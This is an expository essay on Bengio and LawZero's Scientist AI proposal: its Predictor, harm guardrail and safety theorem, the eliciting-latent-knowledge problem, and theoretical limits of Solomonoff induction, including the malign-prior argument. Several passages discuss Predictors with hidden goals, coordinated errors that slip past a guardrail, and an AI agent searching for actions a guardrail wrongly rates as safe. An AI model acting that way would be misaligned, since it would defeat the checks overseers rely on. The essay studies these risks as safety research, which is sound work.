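The Predictor takes a statement and some context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. A second trained model, the Explainer, proposes latent statements that may be relevant, but does not determine whether they are true. LawZero describes the Predictor as an estimator of probabilities and the Explainer as a generator that explores hypotheses.

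If a doctor asks whether a patient who takes the tablet will have fewer migraines next month, the Predictor could answer at once, much as a person gives a quick intuitive guess. Alternatively, the Explainer could propose the latent statement that the tablet works. The Predictor gives this 72%, and then estimates that the patient has a 45% chance of improving if it is true and 27% if it is false. The answer is the weighted average:

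0.72 × 0.45 + 0.28 × 0.27 ≈ 40%

Fifty latent statements would have about a quadrillion combinations of true and false, so the system would average over a random sample of them. It could also show the doctor which statements it used.

The target of training is the posterior given a dataset of n records:

P_n(statement) = P_0(statement | the n records)

P_0 is the prior, which covers all the variables and gives more weight to causal models with shorter descriptions. A causal model is a program that specifies what causes what. P_0 closely resembles Solomonoff's prior, and the answers likewise depend on the choice of prior. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly, so developers need a training objective that moves the Predictor towards it. Bengio and colleagues require this objective, J, to be zero when all the Predictor's answers match the posterior and positive otherwise. They describe training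 as removing inconsistencies, but they don't give a complete formula for J.

This specification is behavioural because it concerns only the probability the Predictor returns for each query. A Predictor that meets it is honest in the proposal's sense, meaning that its answers depend on the prior, the data and the available models, not on the effects those answers would have. An honest Predictor can still be wrong. If the dataset contained only misleading trials, the posterior would be misleading too.

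Developers would have to train a Predictor from scratch on rewritten data, because an existing language model would already have learned to imitate people. In principle the Predictor could lose nothing from this training, since the rewritten records contain all the original text plus information about its source, but the paper includes no experiments showing that current methods can achieve that result.

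### Keeping consequences out of training

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome. If a clinic told its migraine patients that they had a good chance of improving, some might feel hopeful and report fewer migraines. If developers then rewarded the Predictor for its accuracy, they would be rewarding it partly for causing the outcome it predicted. A system trained this way on many subjects might learn to favour forecasts that come true because they are published.

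Consequence-invariant training is meant to prevent this. The objective, the network updates and the choice among saved versions must not depend on the real, predicted or desired effects of releasing the Predictor's answers. Training uses a fixed dataset, and events after release can enter only a later training run, as more records to explain. Taken strictly, the rule would even stop developers from choosing one saved version over another because it had caused less trouble in use.

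The Predictor can still answer questions about the effects of its own forecasts. It treats publication as an intervention, which means asking what would happen if someone published a given number, regardless of why. Suppose that the patient's chance of improving is 40% if nobody publishes a forecast, and that publishing one adds a fifth of the stated probability. Publishing 40% would then make the true chance 48%. The forecast q that remains correct after publication satisfies

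q = 0.40 + 0.20 × q

so the clinic should publish 50%. Some situations have several such forecasts, as when a bank fails only if people expect it to fail, and others have none. The choice then falls to the Scaffold, which is separate code that calls the Predictor and decides what to release. Its rules have to be explicit, so that people can audit them.

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically. Their definition uses exchanges of possible futures that change neither the past nor any prior probability, like relabelling the faces of a fair die before anyone throws it. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if none of these exchanges changes its answers. The exact posterior has this property because it depends only on the prior and the past data.

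They illustrate it with a counter that moves one step left or right at each tick, where the published forecast can influence the direction. Left and right are mirror images, so if an invariant Predictor pushes the counter right at +3, it must push equally hard left at −3. No invariant Predictor can bring the counter to +5 from every starting point, because that would require pushing right at both positions. It could still steer the counter towards zero, which is its own mirror image.

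The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the world has and whether the Predictor's queries can express them, which the authors do not analyse. The world in which a hospital buys the tablet differs in thousands of connected ways from the world in which it doesn't, and an allowed exchange would have to preserve the logic of all of them. The authors also require invariance only of the training process, since a half-trained network will make lopsided errors, and they admit that this invariance is difficult to test from outside. The plain rule against rewarding consequences seems more useful in practice than the formal definition, because developers can at least check their own training code for violations.

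### The guardrail

Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate whether the release would make a specified harm, H, more likely. People have to define H. The guardrail compares the log-odds of H, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of H, with and without the release. It withholds the answer if the release would raise the log-odds by at least a threshold α.

Suppose H is a hundred cases of liver failure from the tablet this year, and α is 0.7, which corresponds to roughly a doubling of the odds. If the Predictor gives H a probability of 0.10% when the system withholds the answer and 0.15% when it releases it, the log-odds rise by about 0.41. This is below α, so the doctor gets her answer. If releasing the answer would raise the probability to 0.30%, the log-odds would rise by about 1.10, and the system would withhold it.

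This rule weights every theory by its probability, whereas under the 2024 rule a single plausible theory could block an action. But the guardrail can still be extremely cautious about rare disasters. If the background chance of H is one in a million, a theory that has only a 1% probability but implies H with certainty raises the odds of H about ten-thousandfold.

The rule assumes that not answering is safe. That may be true when someone asks for a poison recipe but not when someone asks about a drug overdose, and Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need separate analysis. A thousand answers that each pass the test might also do serious damage together. The proposal therefore sets a second limit, A_safe, on the total rise in log-odds over the whole deployment, compared with a system that never answers. Even the exact posterior might exceed this limit, so developers would have to check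 or assume that it doesn't.

### How accurate would it be?

The accuracy argument is about confident mistakes. If the chosen level ρ is 10%, for example, the Predictor makes such a mistake when it gives a probability above 95% but the posterior is below 90%, or a probability below 5% but the posterior is above 10%. With enough training, the share of real queries that produce such mistakes goes to zero.

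The proof is short. Each such failure requires the Predictor to differ from the posterior by more than five percentage points, and Bengio and colleagues assume that differences of any fixed size become vanishingly rare as training continues. The conclusion follows almost directly from this assumption, and the hard part is getting a network to converge. They hold that more computing power will achieve this, but leave the rate of convergence to future work.

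They also cover questions that no experiment could settle. Nobody can observe whether the company's director believed her own press release, but "the posterior probability that she believed it is between 60% and 80%" is a mathematical claim about the prior and the data, and is either true or false. If the Predictor's error were known to be at most five percentage points, an estimate between 65% and 75% would establish the claim.

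All these claims apply in the limit of infinite computing power, and some also require infinite data. At any finite stage, the Predictor may be badly overconfident on some rare queries. The authors compare this to established theories that fail when experiments reach untested conditions. The comparison is fair, but people would want an AI scientist to work in exactly those conditions.

### The safety theorem

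An accurate Predictor is safe if the exact posterior is safe behind its guardrail. Bengio and colleagues offer this as a fallback for readers who doubt their main theorem, which concerns every stage of training, including those when the Predictor is still far from the posterior.

They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe in total. Training involves chance, in the network's starting weights and in the order of the data, so a training run has some probability of producing a dangerous Predictor. To bound it, they sort all possible Predictors into loss bands, which are groups with nearly equal values of J. Two quantities then matter:

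- **R_shell** is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any loss band when the weights are still random.
- **C_bad** is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share within a band, at any stage.

The theorem says

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

An example with two bands shows why. Suppose that, among Predictors with random weights, one in a million is dangerous in the high-loss band and one in ten million in the low-loss band. R_shell is then one in a million. If training multiplies these shares by at most 100, the dangerous share is at most one in 10,000 in the high-loss band and one in 100,000 in the low-loss band. The overall probability of a dangerous Predictor is an average of the shares in the two bands, weighted by the chance that a training run is in each, so it can't exceed one in 10,000. This limit is C_bad times R_shell, and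 the general proof is the same calculation with more bands.

If C_bad were a million instead, the bound would be 1, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. So the safety case depends on the size of two numbers that nobody can directly compute in practice.

The authors argue that R_shell is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They imagine a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, with 100 critical turns in each conversation. The guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns as safe. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^(−20,000). They present this as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

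But that number is tiny almost entirely because errors are assumed to be independent. Errors in a neural network often share a cause. Suppose 1% of Predictors treat any message phrased as a joke as harmless, and this one flaw is enough to misjudge all 10,000 turns. The dangerous share would then be 1%. The paper's reply is that broad errors tend to move a Predictor into a different loss band. But R_shell is the maximum over all bands, so a single bad band is enough to make it large. An appendix gives a sharper bound that treats each band separately.

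The appendix also replaces independence with a geometric argument. It treats a Predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each query. Suppose, again for illustration, that there are a million dimensions, that only 100 of them matter for H, and that a Predictor is dangerous if those 100 contain at least 1% of the arrow's squared length. If the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction, they contain 0.01% on average, and under the appendix's formula the chance that the Predictor is dangerous is at most about 10^(−7,860). The appendix adds allowances for the number of different patterns that could cause H, for uneven starting weights and for the effects of training, all of which would have to stay small by comparison. Bengio and colleagues warn that the advantage can disappear if harmful errors lie in directions that the training objective barely penalises, where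 there are many similar Predictors.

The case for a small C_bad is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal towards dangerous Predictors, so any increase would be accidental. This is a reasonable argument against deliberate selection, but accidental increases are hard to rule out because training also makes networks capable, and a network probably needs considerable skill to produce coordinated errors. The theorem accounts for this by comparing only Predictors with similar values of J. However, random weights almost never produce a network as accurate as a trained one, so nobody can sample random networks in the low-loss bands and count the dangerous ones.

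Researchers could still test parts of the argument. They could search for dangerous Predictors within a narrow loss band, and finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small. They could also check whether features visible during training, such as the size of the updates, predict which networks are dangerous. If they do, that would suggest that C_bad is large. The authors acknowledge that failing to find dangerous Predictors would not prove that they are rare.

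### What is proved, and what is left out

Bengio and colleagues use "theorem" and "proposition" only for results that follow from stated definitions and requirements. These include the consequence-invariance of the exact posterior, the rarity of confident mistakes once the Predictor converges, and the safety bound once C_bad exists. They assume that at least one of their causal models is correct, that the data are informative and not chosen to cause harm, that the Predictor converges, and that the exact posterior is safe behind its guardrail. They offer only plausibility arguments that plain statements about the world will dominate the explanations, that these statements will mean what they appear to mean, and that R_shell and C_bad are small. They have not shown that R_shell is small in any specific scenario.

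The safety argument does not cover people who misuse an honest Predictor, or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It measures danger by the posterior's estimates, so it does not count hazards that the data don't reveal. It also does not cover hostile queries, interactions between several Predictors, or agents built around a Predictor. The last omission matters because the Scaffold may call an ordinary AI agent, so the complete system can have goals even if the Predictor has none.

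The authors also leave the definition of H to people. They think a definition that could withstand a powerful system searching for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They believe the definition their proposal uses can be imperfect, because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis, and training never pushes the Predictor to get around it.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, calls the argument a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. It also claims no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may hold for training, since J rewards both, but it doesn't hold for the whole system. A stricter guardrail withholds more correct answers, and lowering A_safe classifies more Predictors as dangerous, which can raise R_shell and weaken the bound.

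### Is the Bayesian part necessary?

In online discussions in 2024, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that the Bayesian part of Bengio's plan added little, because developers can already train an ensemble, a group of networks with different random starting weights, and compare their answers. In Greenblatt's view, each trained network is roughly a random draw from the posterior. An ensemble of N networks therefore can't reliably reveal possibilities with a probability far below 1/N, but he doubted that detecting them would help. At such low probabilities, he argued, there would always be some hypothesis like "harm occurs whenever humans wouldn't understand what is happening", and a system that took it seriously would never act.

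Joar Skalse, who had written a paper with Bengio and others on AI with quantitative safety guarantees, replied that the main benefit would come in unfamiliar situations. Ordinary training settles on one pattern that fits the data, even when several fit. His examples were a network meant to tell types of tank apart that instead learned to tell night from day, and an agent meant to collect coins that instead learned to go to the right. A Bayesian reasoner would keep both patterns as possibilities and be unsure when they disagreed. Ensembles are supposed to do this too, but Skalse said they hadn't helped much in practice.

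Greenblatt answered that a Bayesian method would do no better if its prior favoured the same false patterns, and that if another prior were better, developers could steer ordinary training towards it. Skalse agreed that a Bayesian learner with the prior implicit in ordinary networks would, in the limit, behave much like a large ensemble. He still thought a Bayesian method might need fewer resources, allow better proofs, handle very improbable events more easily or have a prior that people could read, but he called these benefits speculative without a concrete algorithm. Greenblatt valued only the readable prior and did not think it required Bayesian methods. Another participant recalled that a Bayesian method applied to a large language model in 2021 had not improved on an ensemble.

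Greenblatt seems to have the stronger argument, because nobody in the exchange could point to a case where Bayesian averaging had clearly done better. But unlike an ordinary ensemble, the 2026 design rewrites the data, states its latent variables in plain language and puts its prior on causal models instead of network weights. This brings it closer to the kind of hypotheses Greenblatt had said he would welcome, which people can understand and which also predict well. Skalse's remaining question, whether the approximation works in practice, still needs to be tested by experiment.

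### Getting a model to report what it represents

Greenblatt also objected that nearly all the interesting work is in eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents as true. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out the problem in 2021, using the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. If a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing photograph, the camera shows nothing wrong, but a sufficiently capable AI may internally represent that the diamond is gone.

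Developers could train the AI to answer questions about the diamond in simple cases where people know the truth. But in those cases, an AI that reports whether the diamond is there gives the same answers as an AI that reports what a person watching the camera would believe, so training can't distinguish them. Their answers differ only when something makes the camera image misleading, which is when people most need the right answer. In the migraine example, the Predictor's probability for "the tablet prevents migraine" might instead be its probability that well-informed doctors would say so, which would matter only where the doctors were wrong.

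Bengio explained in his 2025 talk that people can normally question a model only about the kinds of variable it has seen examples of. To get around this, he proposes using natural language for everything. For example, the words "the tablet prevents migraine" appear in a press release and also name the latent statement, so the system may learn to connect the two even though nobody tells it whether the statement is true. He thinks such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie.

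In the paper's development of this reply, the Explainer must state which latent statements it relies on, the Predictor gives each a probability, and those probabilities determine the final answer. A false explanation that sounded good would be inconsistent with the Predictor's other probabilities, which J would penalise. Bengio and colleagues accept that this only partly solves ELK, since a network may contain information that it can't express in words. But they argue that a hidden goal would be dangerous only if it showed up in the explanations, where people could find it, or caused a long series of coordinated errors, which the safety theorem makes unlikely.

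This would catch explanations that contradict other evidence, but "what well-informed doctors would say" need not contradict anything. The system has to model doctors anyway to explain what they write, so using that model to answer questions about tablets might even be simpler. Greenblatt similarly said that in Bayesian methods, too much of the prior would consist of hypotheses that imitate people. Another participant in the 2024 discussion asked what information could distinguish a network that is confident, correct and beyond human understanding from one that is confidently giving false answers. The paper's reply assumes that plain facts explain the data more simply than human opinions do. That may well be true where measurements are plentiful, but it is least certain in areas that people don't understand.

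Skalse suggested training a network to directly predict the variables that define harm. People wouldn't understand how such a network worked, but they could easily see whether it predicted harm. He acknowledged that people might not trust it much without a further guarantee. Training it would also require correct values for those variables, which nobody has in the hard cases.

### From theory to a working system

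*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique on a discussion forum, argues that success could lead to the same alignment failures as agentic AI, and that the method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons. Its author also finds it hard to see how an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. The 2026 paper partly answers this objection. The Predictor can model its own published forecasts, and the design prevents only the effects of those forecasts from guiding its training.

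The Logic, a Canadian business publication, reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models, so its first product may be more modest than an independent scientist. A guardrail would be a useful test of the proposal because it has to estimate the probability of harm, and researchers could compare its estimates with those of an ordinary ensemble. It would also be a demanding use, since the agent under supervision might search for actions that the Predictor wrongly rates as safe. The safety theorem covers only goals that arise inside the Predictor, so it gives no protection against such an agent.

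The 2026 paper is theoretical, and LawZero proposed experiments alongside it to test its assumptions. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero called essential for training and evaluating core components of the Scientist AI at scale. Bengio and colleagues suggest a cheaper trial, in which an existing language model would be trained further on contextualized data with their objective, then tested to see whether it reasons more accurately and behaves more safely. A good result would be evidence for the method, but it couldn't show that a Predictor trained from scratch would work, because the model in the trial would have begun by imitating people.

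## Mathematical limits on a universal rule of inference

Solomonoff's definition of good inference is short, but no computer can calculate its answers, and somebody has to choose the programming language that determines which hypotheses count as simple. The Scientist AI has much the same problems, and several theorems suggest that a cleverer definition wouldn't remove them. Most of these theorems show that no rule can be the best in every possible world, which leaves open whether some rule is good enough in ours.

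### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published a proof aimed at Rudolf Carnap, who had hoped to find a formal rule for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Tom Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) restates the proof as a conflict between two conditions on a universal predictor. It should eventually learn every pattern that a program can generate, and it should itself be a program, but no predictor can meet both conditions.

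For any predictor that a computer can run, the proof constructs a sequence of bits that it predicts badly. At each step, the predictor is run on the bits so far. If it gives a 1 a probability of 50% or more, the next bit is a 0, and otherwise the next bit is a 1. The predictor therefore never gives more than 50% to the bit that actually comes next. Yet the sequence has a pattern, because a program can generate it by running the predictor and applying this rule.

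An old rule due to Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how bad this can look. It sets the probability that the next bit is a 1 at

(ones so far + 1) / (bits so far + 2)

Before any bits arrive, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/2 that the next bit is 1, so the sequence that defeats it starts with 0. The rule then gives 1/3, so the second bit is 1. The probability returns to 1/2 and then falls to 2/5, so the next two bits are 0 and 1, and the sequence keeps alternating forever. Laplace's rule loses at least 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) of logarithmic score on every bit, so after 1,000 bits it is at least 693 behind a program that simply predicts alternating bits.

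A programmer could revise the rule to handle alternation, but the revised rule is also a program, so the same construction produces a new sequence on which it fails.

Solomonoff's reasoner avoids this problem only because no computer can run it. Leonid Levin, who made Solomonoff's theory rigorous around 1970, allowed hypotheses that may stop producing output partway through. A computer can list all of these, but Sterkenburg gives a second construction that defeats any universal predictor whose predictions a computer could approximate from below, with estimates that only rise. The sequence begins with ones and continues until the estimated probability of another 1 rises above 50%. This must happen eventually, because a universal predictor has to learn the pattern "all ones". The next digit is a 0, and then the process repeats. A program can generate this sequence, yet the predictor favours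 a 1 just before each of its infinitely many zeros.

A computer can therefore approach Solomonoff's predictions only in a weaker sense. The calculation eventually settles on the right number, but nothing in it shows when it has. Anyone who uses it has to stop at some point, and if a program decides when, the whole procedure is a program and Putnam's original argument applies to it.

The defender can respond with a weaker guarantee, for example by averaging 1,000 forecasting programs as a Bayesian would, starting with equal weights. As with Solomonoff's mixture, the average's total score can trail the best program's only by a fixed amount, here ln(1,000), or about 6.9. This holds on every sequence, including one built by an adversary, and a computer can run the average. Under Putnam's construction, the average still loses at least 693 over 1,000 bits, but each of the 1,000 programs loses at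 least 686. An adversary therefore can't make the average do badly without making every program in it do badly. The pool can be infinite if a program can list its members, which is possible for the set of all programs stopped by a timer after a million steps.

So a computable rule can match every rival on a list, but no computable rule can match every computable rival.

### The same trick against calibration

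In 1985 the statisticians David Oakes and Philip Dawid showed that calibration has the same limit. In one possible climate, it rains whenever the forecaster announces less than a 50% chance of rain and stays dry whenever she announces 50% or more. When she announces 30%, for example, it rains every time instead of 30% of the time. Every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points, so no fixed method of forecasting can be calibrated in every possible climate.

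Whether Laplace's rule is calibrated on the alternating sequence depends on the definition of calibration. Its forecasts stay close to 50%, and half of the bits are ones, so it would seem calibrated to someone who rounded the forecasts and checked only averages. But the odd-numbered bits are all zeros and the even-numbered bits are all ones, so the forecasts are far from the frequency in either group. A stricter definition requires the forecasts to match the frequencies in every group that a program can pick out in advance. The construction prevents calibration in this stricter sense.

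A defender can point out that the climate in this example responds to the forecast. Real weather doesn't, although patients and investors sometimes do. A forecaster can also escape the problem by choosing her announcement partly at random, provided the outcome is fixed before that choice is made. The example doesn't contradict a theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, which guarantees that a forecaster's probabilities converge on the true ones, except on sequences that have probability zero. But the guarantee holds only if her prior includes the process that generates the data.

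### What the no-free-lunch theorems assume

In the 1990s David Wolpert proved that, on average, every learning algorithm does equally well on cases it hasn't seen. His theorem is the best known of the "no free lunch" results, and people often cite it as proof that no general method of learning can exist. Its conclusion depends heavily on what the average covers.

Suppose a learner has ten red mushrooms, each either edible or poisonous, and knows that the first nine are poisonous. Of the 1,024 ways to label the ten mushrooms, only two agree with these observations, one in which the tenth is poisonous and one in which it is edible. If every labelling counts equally, the learner's guess about the tenth has a 50% chance of being right whatever method she uses. The theorem generalizes this example, assuming a finite set of possible cases, a score that counts only unseen cases, and an average that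 gives every possible labelling equal weight.

The last assumption amounts to deciding each label by a coin toss, so observing some labels gives no information about the others. Programs shorter than 900 bits can produce fewer than one in 2^100 (about one in 10^30) of all 1,000-bit sequences. Someone who gives every sequence equal weight is therefore not neutral, but almost certain in advance that the world contains no useful patterns. Solomonoff's prior gives patterned sequences much more weight, and the theorem doesn't apply to averages that use it.

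Machine learning textbooks contain another version, which doesn't take an average. For any learner whose training sample covers less than half of the possible cases, there is some world in which a perfect rule exists but the learner has at least a one-in-seven chance of ending up wrong on at least an eighth of cases. This version assumes that any possible rule could be the true one. A learner that can assume the true rule comes from a suitably limited class can often learn it from a small sample.

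Sterkenburg notes that an exact no-free-lunch theorem has to specify both the learning problem and what counts as success, and that sufficiently weak definitions of success do allow free lunches. For example, the guarantee for the average of 1,000 programs holds on every sequence because it requires only that the average do about as well as the programs in it.

Even with these corrections, the theorems show that no learner can be expected to do well on unseen cases without an assumption about how those cases resemble the seen ones. Solomonoff induction assumes that a program could have generated the data. This assumption is very broad, but the method also requires a choice of which programs to try first.

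### The language that measures simplicity

A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another, so the universal prior depends on the language. The standard reply is the invariance theorem. If a translator from language B into language A takes c bits, every program in B has an equivalent in A that is at most c bits longer. A reasoner who uses A therefore gives each hypothesis at least 2^(−c) times the weight that a reasoner who uses B gives it. Her total score can never fall more than c bits behind the other reasoner's, and c doesn't grow as the data accumulate.

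Whether a constant matters depends on how much data there is. Suppose c is 10,000 bits. That is negligible for a camera that delivers billions of bits a second, but a trial that records whether each of 300 patients recovered delivers only 300 bits. A reasoner who said "50%" for every patient would lose just 300 bits, so a promise to lose no more than 10,000 is worthless here. A real system would come to the trial after reading a library, which would have used up most of the 10,000 bits, but the theorem doesn't prevent the remaining errors from falling on this trial.

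Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, looked for the worst effects an unlucky choice of language could have. One of their constructions, adapted here to prediction, is a language in which every program must begin with a key of a million bits. The computer flips each of the first million bits of the program's output if the corresponding bit of the key is a 1. Since every key has the same weight, every sequence of a million bits is equally likely to begin the output. The reasoner therefore gives each of these bits a 50% chance of being a 1, even if every bit she has seen is a 1, and she learns nothing from them about the bits that follow. This language can still express every program, and defining it takes only a few lines.

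Nobody would choose that language on purpose, but it is hard to say exactly what is wrong with it. Markus Müller looked for a natural choice by supposing that machines simulate one another, and that a shorter translator makes a simulation more likely. He asked which machines would turn up most often in the long run, and proved that the proportions never settle. Another idea is to accept only languages with short translators to and from some reference language, but that still requires choosing the reference language.

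Sterkenburg explains why the invariance theorem is less reassuring than it sounds. For any two languages chosen in advance, the difference between their measures of complexity, divided by the amount of data, shrinks towards zero as the data grow. But once the data are fixed, a suitable choice of language can make the difference arbitrarily large. He also shows that any prediction program counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction, given a suitable language and suitable limits on computing time. As a specification, "approximate Solomonoff induction" therefore rules out no program until someone names the language.

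The philosopher Sven Neth argues that supporters of Solomonoff induction can't use two of their defenses together. They answer the complaint that nobody can compute it by recommending approximations. They answer the complaint that it depends on the choice of language by saying that different choices lead to the same predictions in the long run. But that convergence holds for the ideal method, and two computable approximations need not agree even in the long run.

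When the reasoner also acts, the choice of language can permanently harm its performance. Leike and Hutter's main results concern AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses the universal prior to choose the actions it expects to bring the most reward. Suppose its prior gives nearly all the weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows a certain policy, but never rewards the agent again once it departs from that policy. The agent will follow the policy, and while it does, it will see no evidence against its belief. The policy may be a poor one. In a game that gives one point for each correct guess, the agent might stick to a policy that is right a third of the time, even though random guessing would be right half the time.

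The translator that measures this distortion needs only about ten bits to make the agent keep the policy unless it expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward. A reasoner who only predicts would lose at most ten bits of score in total from the same distortion. Leike and Hutter note that an agent can escape such traps by exploring more, but a known method of doing so requires it to try actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. A scientist who chooses her own experiments is in a similar position, because she never sees the results of the experiments she rules out based on her prior.

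### Programs with inhabitants

In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior might be "malign" because some of the programs in the sum simulate entire universes. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* summarises the argument that many programs will contain agents with preferences, and that these agents will try to influence the prior and succeed.

Suppose people feed a camera's output to a universal predictor and base important decisions on its predictions. One hypothesis that fits the data is a program that simulates our universe and reads off the camera's bits. Another is a program that simulates a different universe, where a very old civilisation has worked out that predictors like this one exist. Its members simulate universes like ours to learn what the camera sees. They arrange part of their own world to reproduce those bits exactly until a decision they care about, and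 then to show whatever will influence the decision in their favour.

The prior compares only the lengths of the two programs. The honest one might need 400 bits for the physics of our universe and 300 bits to specify which of its events are the camera's output. The other might need 400 bits for its physics, 100 bits to find a signal that its inhabitants have made as conspicuous as they can, and 60 bits to specify which camera they chose to imitate. The second program would be 140 bits shorter, so the prior would favour it by a factor of 2^140. These numbers are invented, and nobody can compute the real ones. If locating the camera took 100 bits and locating the signal took 300, the honest program would be 260 bits shorter and the prior would favour it instead.

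Christiano later retold the argument as a story, in the discussion of a critical post called *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. He thinks finding the camera is hard because nobody designed it for a program to read. Its data might be magnetised spots on a hard drive that is moving through space at high speed. The other civilisation could build data sources that are easy to locate, such as patterns in star-sized clumps of matter or events of unprecedented energy, and it could use many of them at once. It needn't be devoted to the project, since a probability of only 1% that it went ahead would add just seven bits.

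The critic replied that the inhabitants can't know what their program outputs. Suppose the machine running their universe has 80 instructions, each of which might write a 0, a 1 or nothing. That gives 3^80 possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. Nothing inside their world depends on the output, so no amount of intelligence would help them guess it. A signal that looks conspicuous to them might be unrelated to what the machine writes.

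Christiano replied that the camera has the same problem. Most ways of reading bits from a universe produce garbage, and he expects that most of the rest would find a signal built to be found before they found an ordinary camera. This seems to answer the objection as stated, because the inhabitants only need to do better than a camera that nobody designed to be found. But his reply is still a guess about the lengths of programs that nobody has written.

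A later sceptic asked, in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, whether anyone could understand the prior well enough to manipulate it without having the computing power to use it. Someone replied that such gaps are common, since algorithms for the same problem can differ enormously in efficiency. Efficiency matters because real predictors must limit how long each hypothesis may run. A strict limit would exclude programs that simulate a civilisation for billions of years, as well as any complete simulation of our own universe. The argument about full universes doesn't settle whether an approximate hypothesis that needs little computation could still involve something that behaves like a manipulative agent.

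Solomonoff's bound also limits how many errors the manipulators can cause. If the honest program is 700 bits long and the data involve no chance, they can cause at most 700 wrong guesses in total, although one of these might concern whether a reactor is safe. The argument about manipulators shows that nobody can assume the shortest program fitting the data is a plain description of the world, but it hasn't shown that the universal prior is malign.

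### Truths that no formula can define

Solomonoff's hypotheses are all programs, so a world that no program could describe starts at zero probability and stays there. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked in 1985 that, as far as he knew, nature isn't restricted to what can be computed.

In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Wei Dai imagines an alien offering us a box that, it claims, correctly tells whether any given program will eventually stop. No program can do this, so Solomonoff's reasoner gives the claim a probability of zero. Most people would give it a small chance, and would take it more seriously after the box had answered a thousand test questions correctly. One could extend the definition to include every hypothesis that some richer formal language can describe, including this box, but Dai argues that the problem would remain however far the definition was extended.

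But Alfred Tarski proved that no sufficiently rich formal language can define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it could also express "this sentence is not true", which would be true exactly when it was not true. A box that outputs which sentences of the richer language are true therefore cannot be described in that language, so the repaired reasoner gives it zero probability. Extending the language again leaves another box with the same problem. Dai concludes that no formal rule of this kind would capture all the inductive reasoning that people would endorse.

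Dai adds an argument based on Berry's paradox. For any prior P, "the first object to which P gives a probability below some extremely small number" is a short description, so the object it describes seems to deserve a higher probability than P gives it. One reader objected that the description doesn't count because nobody could use it to compute the object. Dai replied that we can't be sure physics rules out a device that could find it.

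Some readers accepted the zero, arguing that no known physics requires anything a computer can't calculate. A better defence is that Solomonoff's reasoner would soon learn to rely on the alien's box if people asked the box about programs whose behaviour they could later confirm, because a short program can express the hypothesis that the confirmed answer will match the box's answer. The reasoner would struggle to predict the box's answer to a hard question before hearing it, but so would every other computable forecaster. It would be wrong only about the general claim that the box is always right.

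Dai asks whether an AI that approximated Solomonoff induction might do as well as anything else we could build, even with beliefs that we would consider incorrect. It may well do so as a forecaster that people judge by its predictions, but if people consult it as a scientist about general laws, it is a more serious fault if it wrongly assigns zero probability to one.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, use Tarski's theorem to prove a precise limit of this kind. They start from two requirements Putnam set for a logic of induction. Its language should be able to express scientific hypotheses, which they take to require at least arithmetic, and its probabilities should be accessible, ideally to a computer.

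Suppose a reasoner is certain of every theorem of ordinary arithmetic, and the probability she gives to "every number has property F" equals the limit of the probabilities she gives to the first ten numbers all having it, then the first hundred, and so on. The second condition is close to the requirement on universal laws that logical induction cannot satisfy. Mercier and colleagues show that the two conditions force her to give every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0. An arithmetical formula for her probabilities would therefore define arithmetical truth, which Tarski proved impossible. So her probabilities can't be defined in arithmetic, which means that no computer can calculate them.

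Dropping the second condition helps, but a computer still cannot calculate the probabilities, even if they only have to be consistent and give certainty to every theorem. If it could, it could go through the sentences of arithmetic one by one and accept either the sentence or its negation, whichever still has a positive probability together with everything accepted so far. This would settle every question in arithmetic without contradiction, which Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies no program can do. At best, a calculation can approach the probabilities in the limit. No one knows at any finite stage how far off the current value is, or even whether it is too high or too low. Mercier and colleagues point out that many statistical methods are also exact only in the limit, but statisticians know how quickly those methods converge.

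Logical induction avoids this result because its prices have to be consistent only in the limit. Mercier and colleagues suggest weakening the requirement in a similar way, so that a reasoner has to conclude B only once she has learned both A and that A implies B. They have not shown how to build such a reasoner, and they expect the richer mathematics of physics to make the problem harder.

### Good enough for what?

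The no-free-lunch theorems, which average over all possible problems, give little reason to worry about an AI scientist, because the problems it will face are not a random selection from that set. File compression has a similar limit. No lossless program can shorten every file, because there are fewer short files than long ones, but compression still works in practice because the files people own are not a random selection from all possible files.

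Putnam's sequences are similarly rare, because they arise only where something computes the predictor's forecasts and does the opposite. Rocks and proteins don't do this, but an opponent with a copy of the predictor could, as could an AI agent that learns which actions a guardrail wrongly rates as safe. A rule of inference might therefore be good enough for geology but not for supervising another machine.

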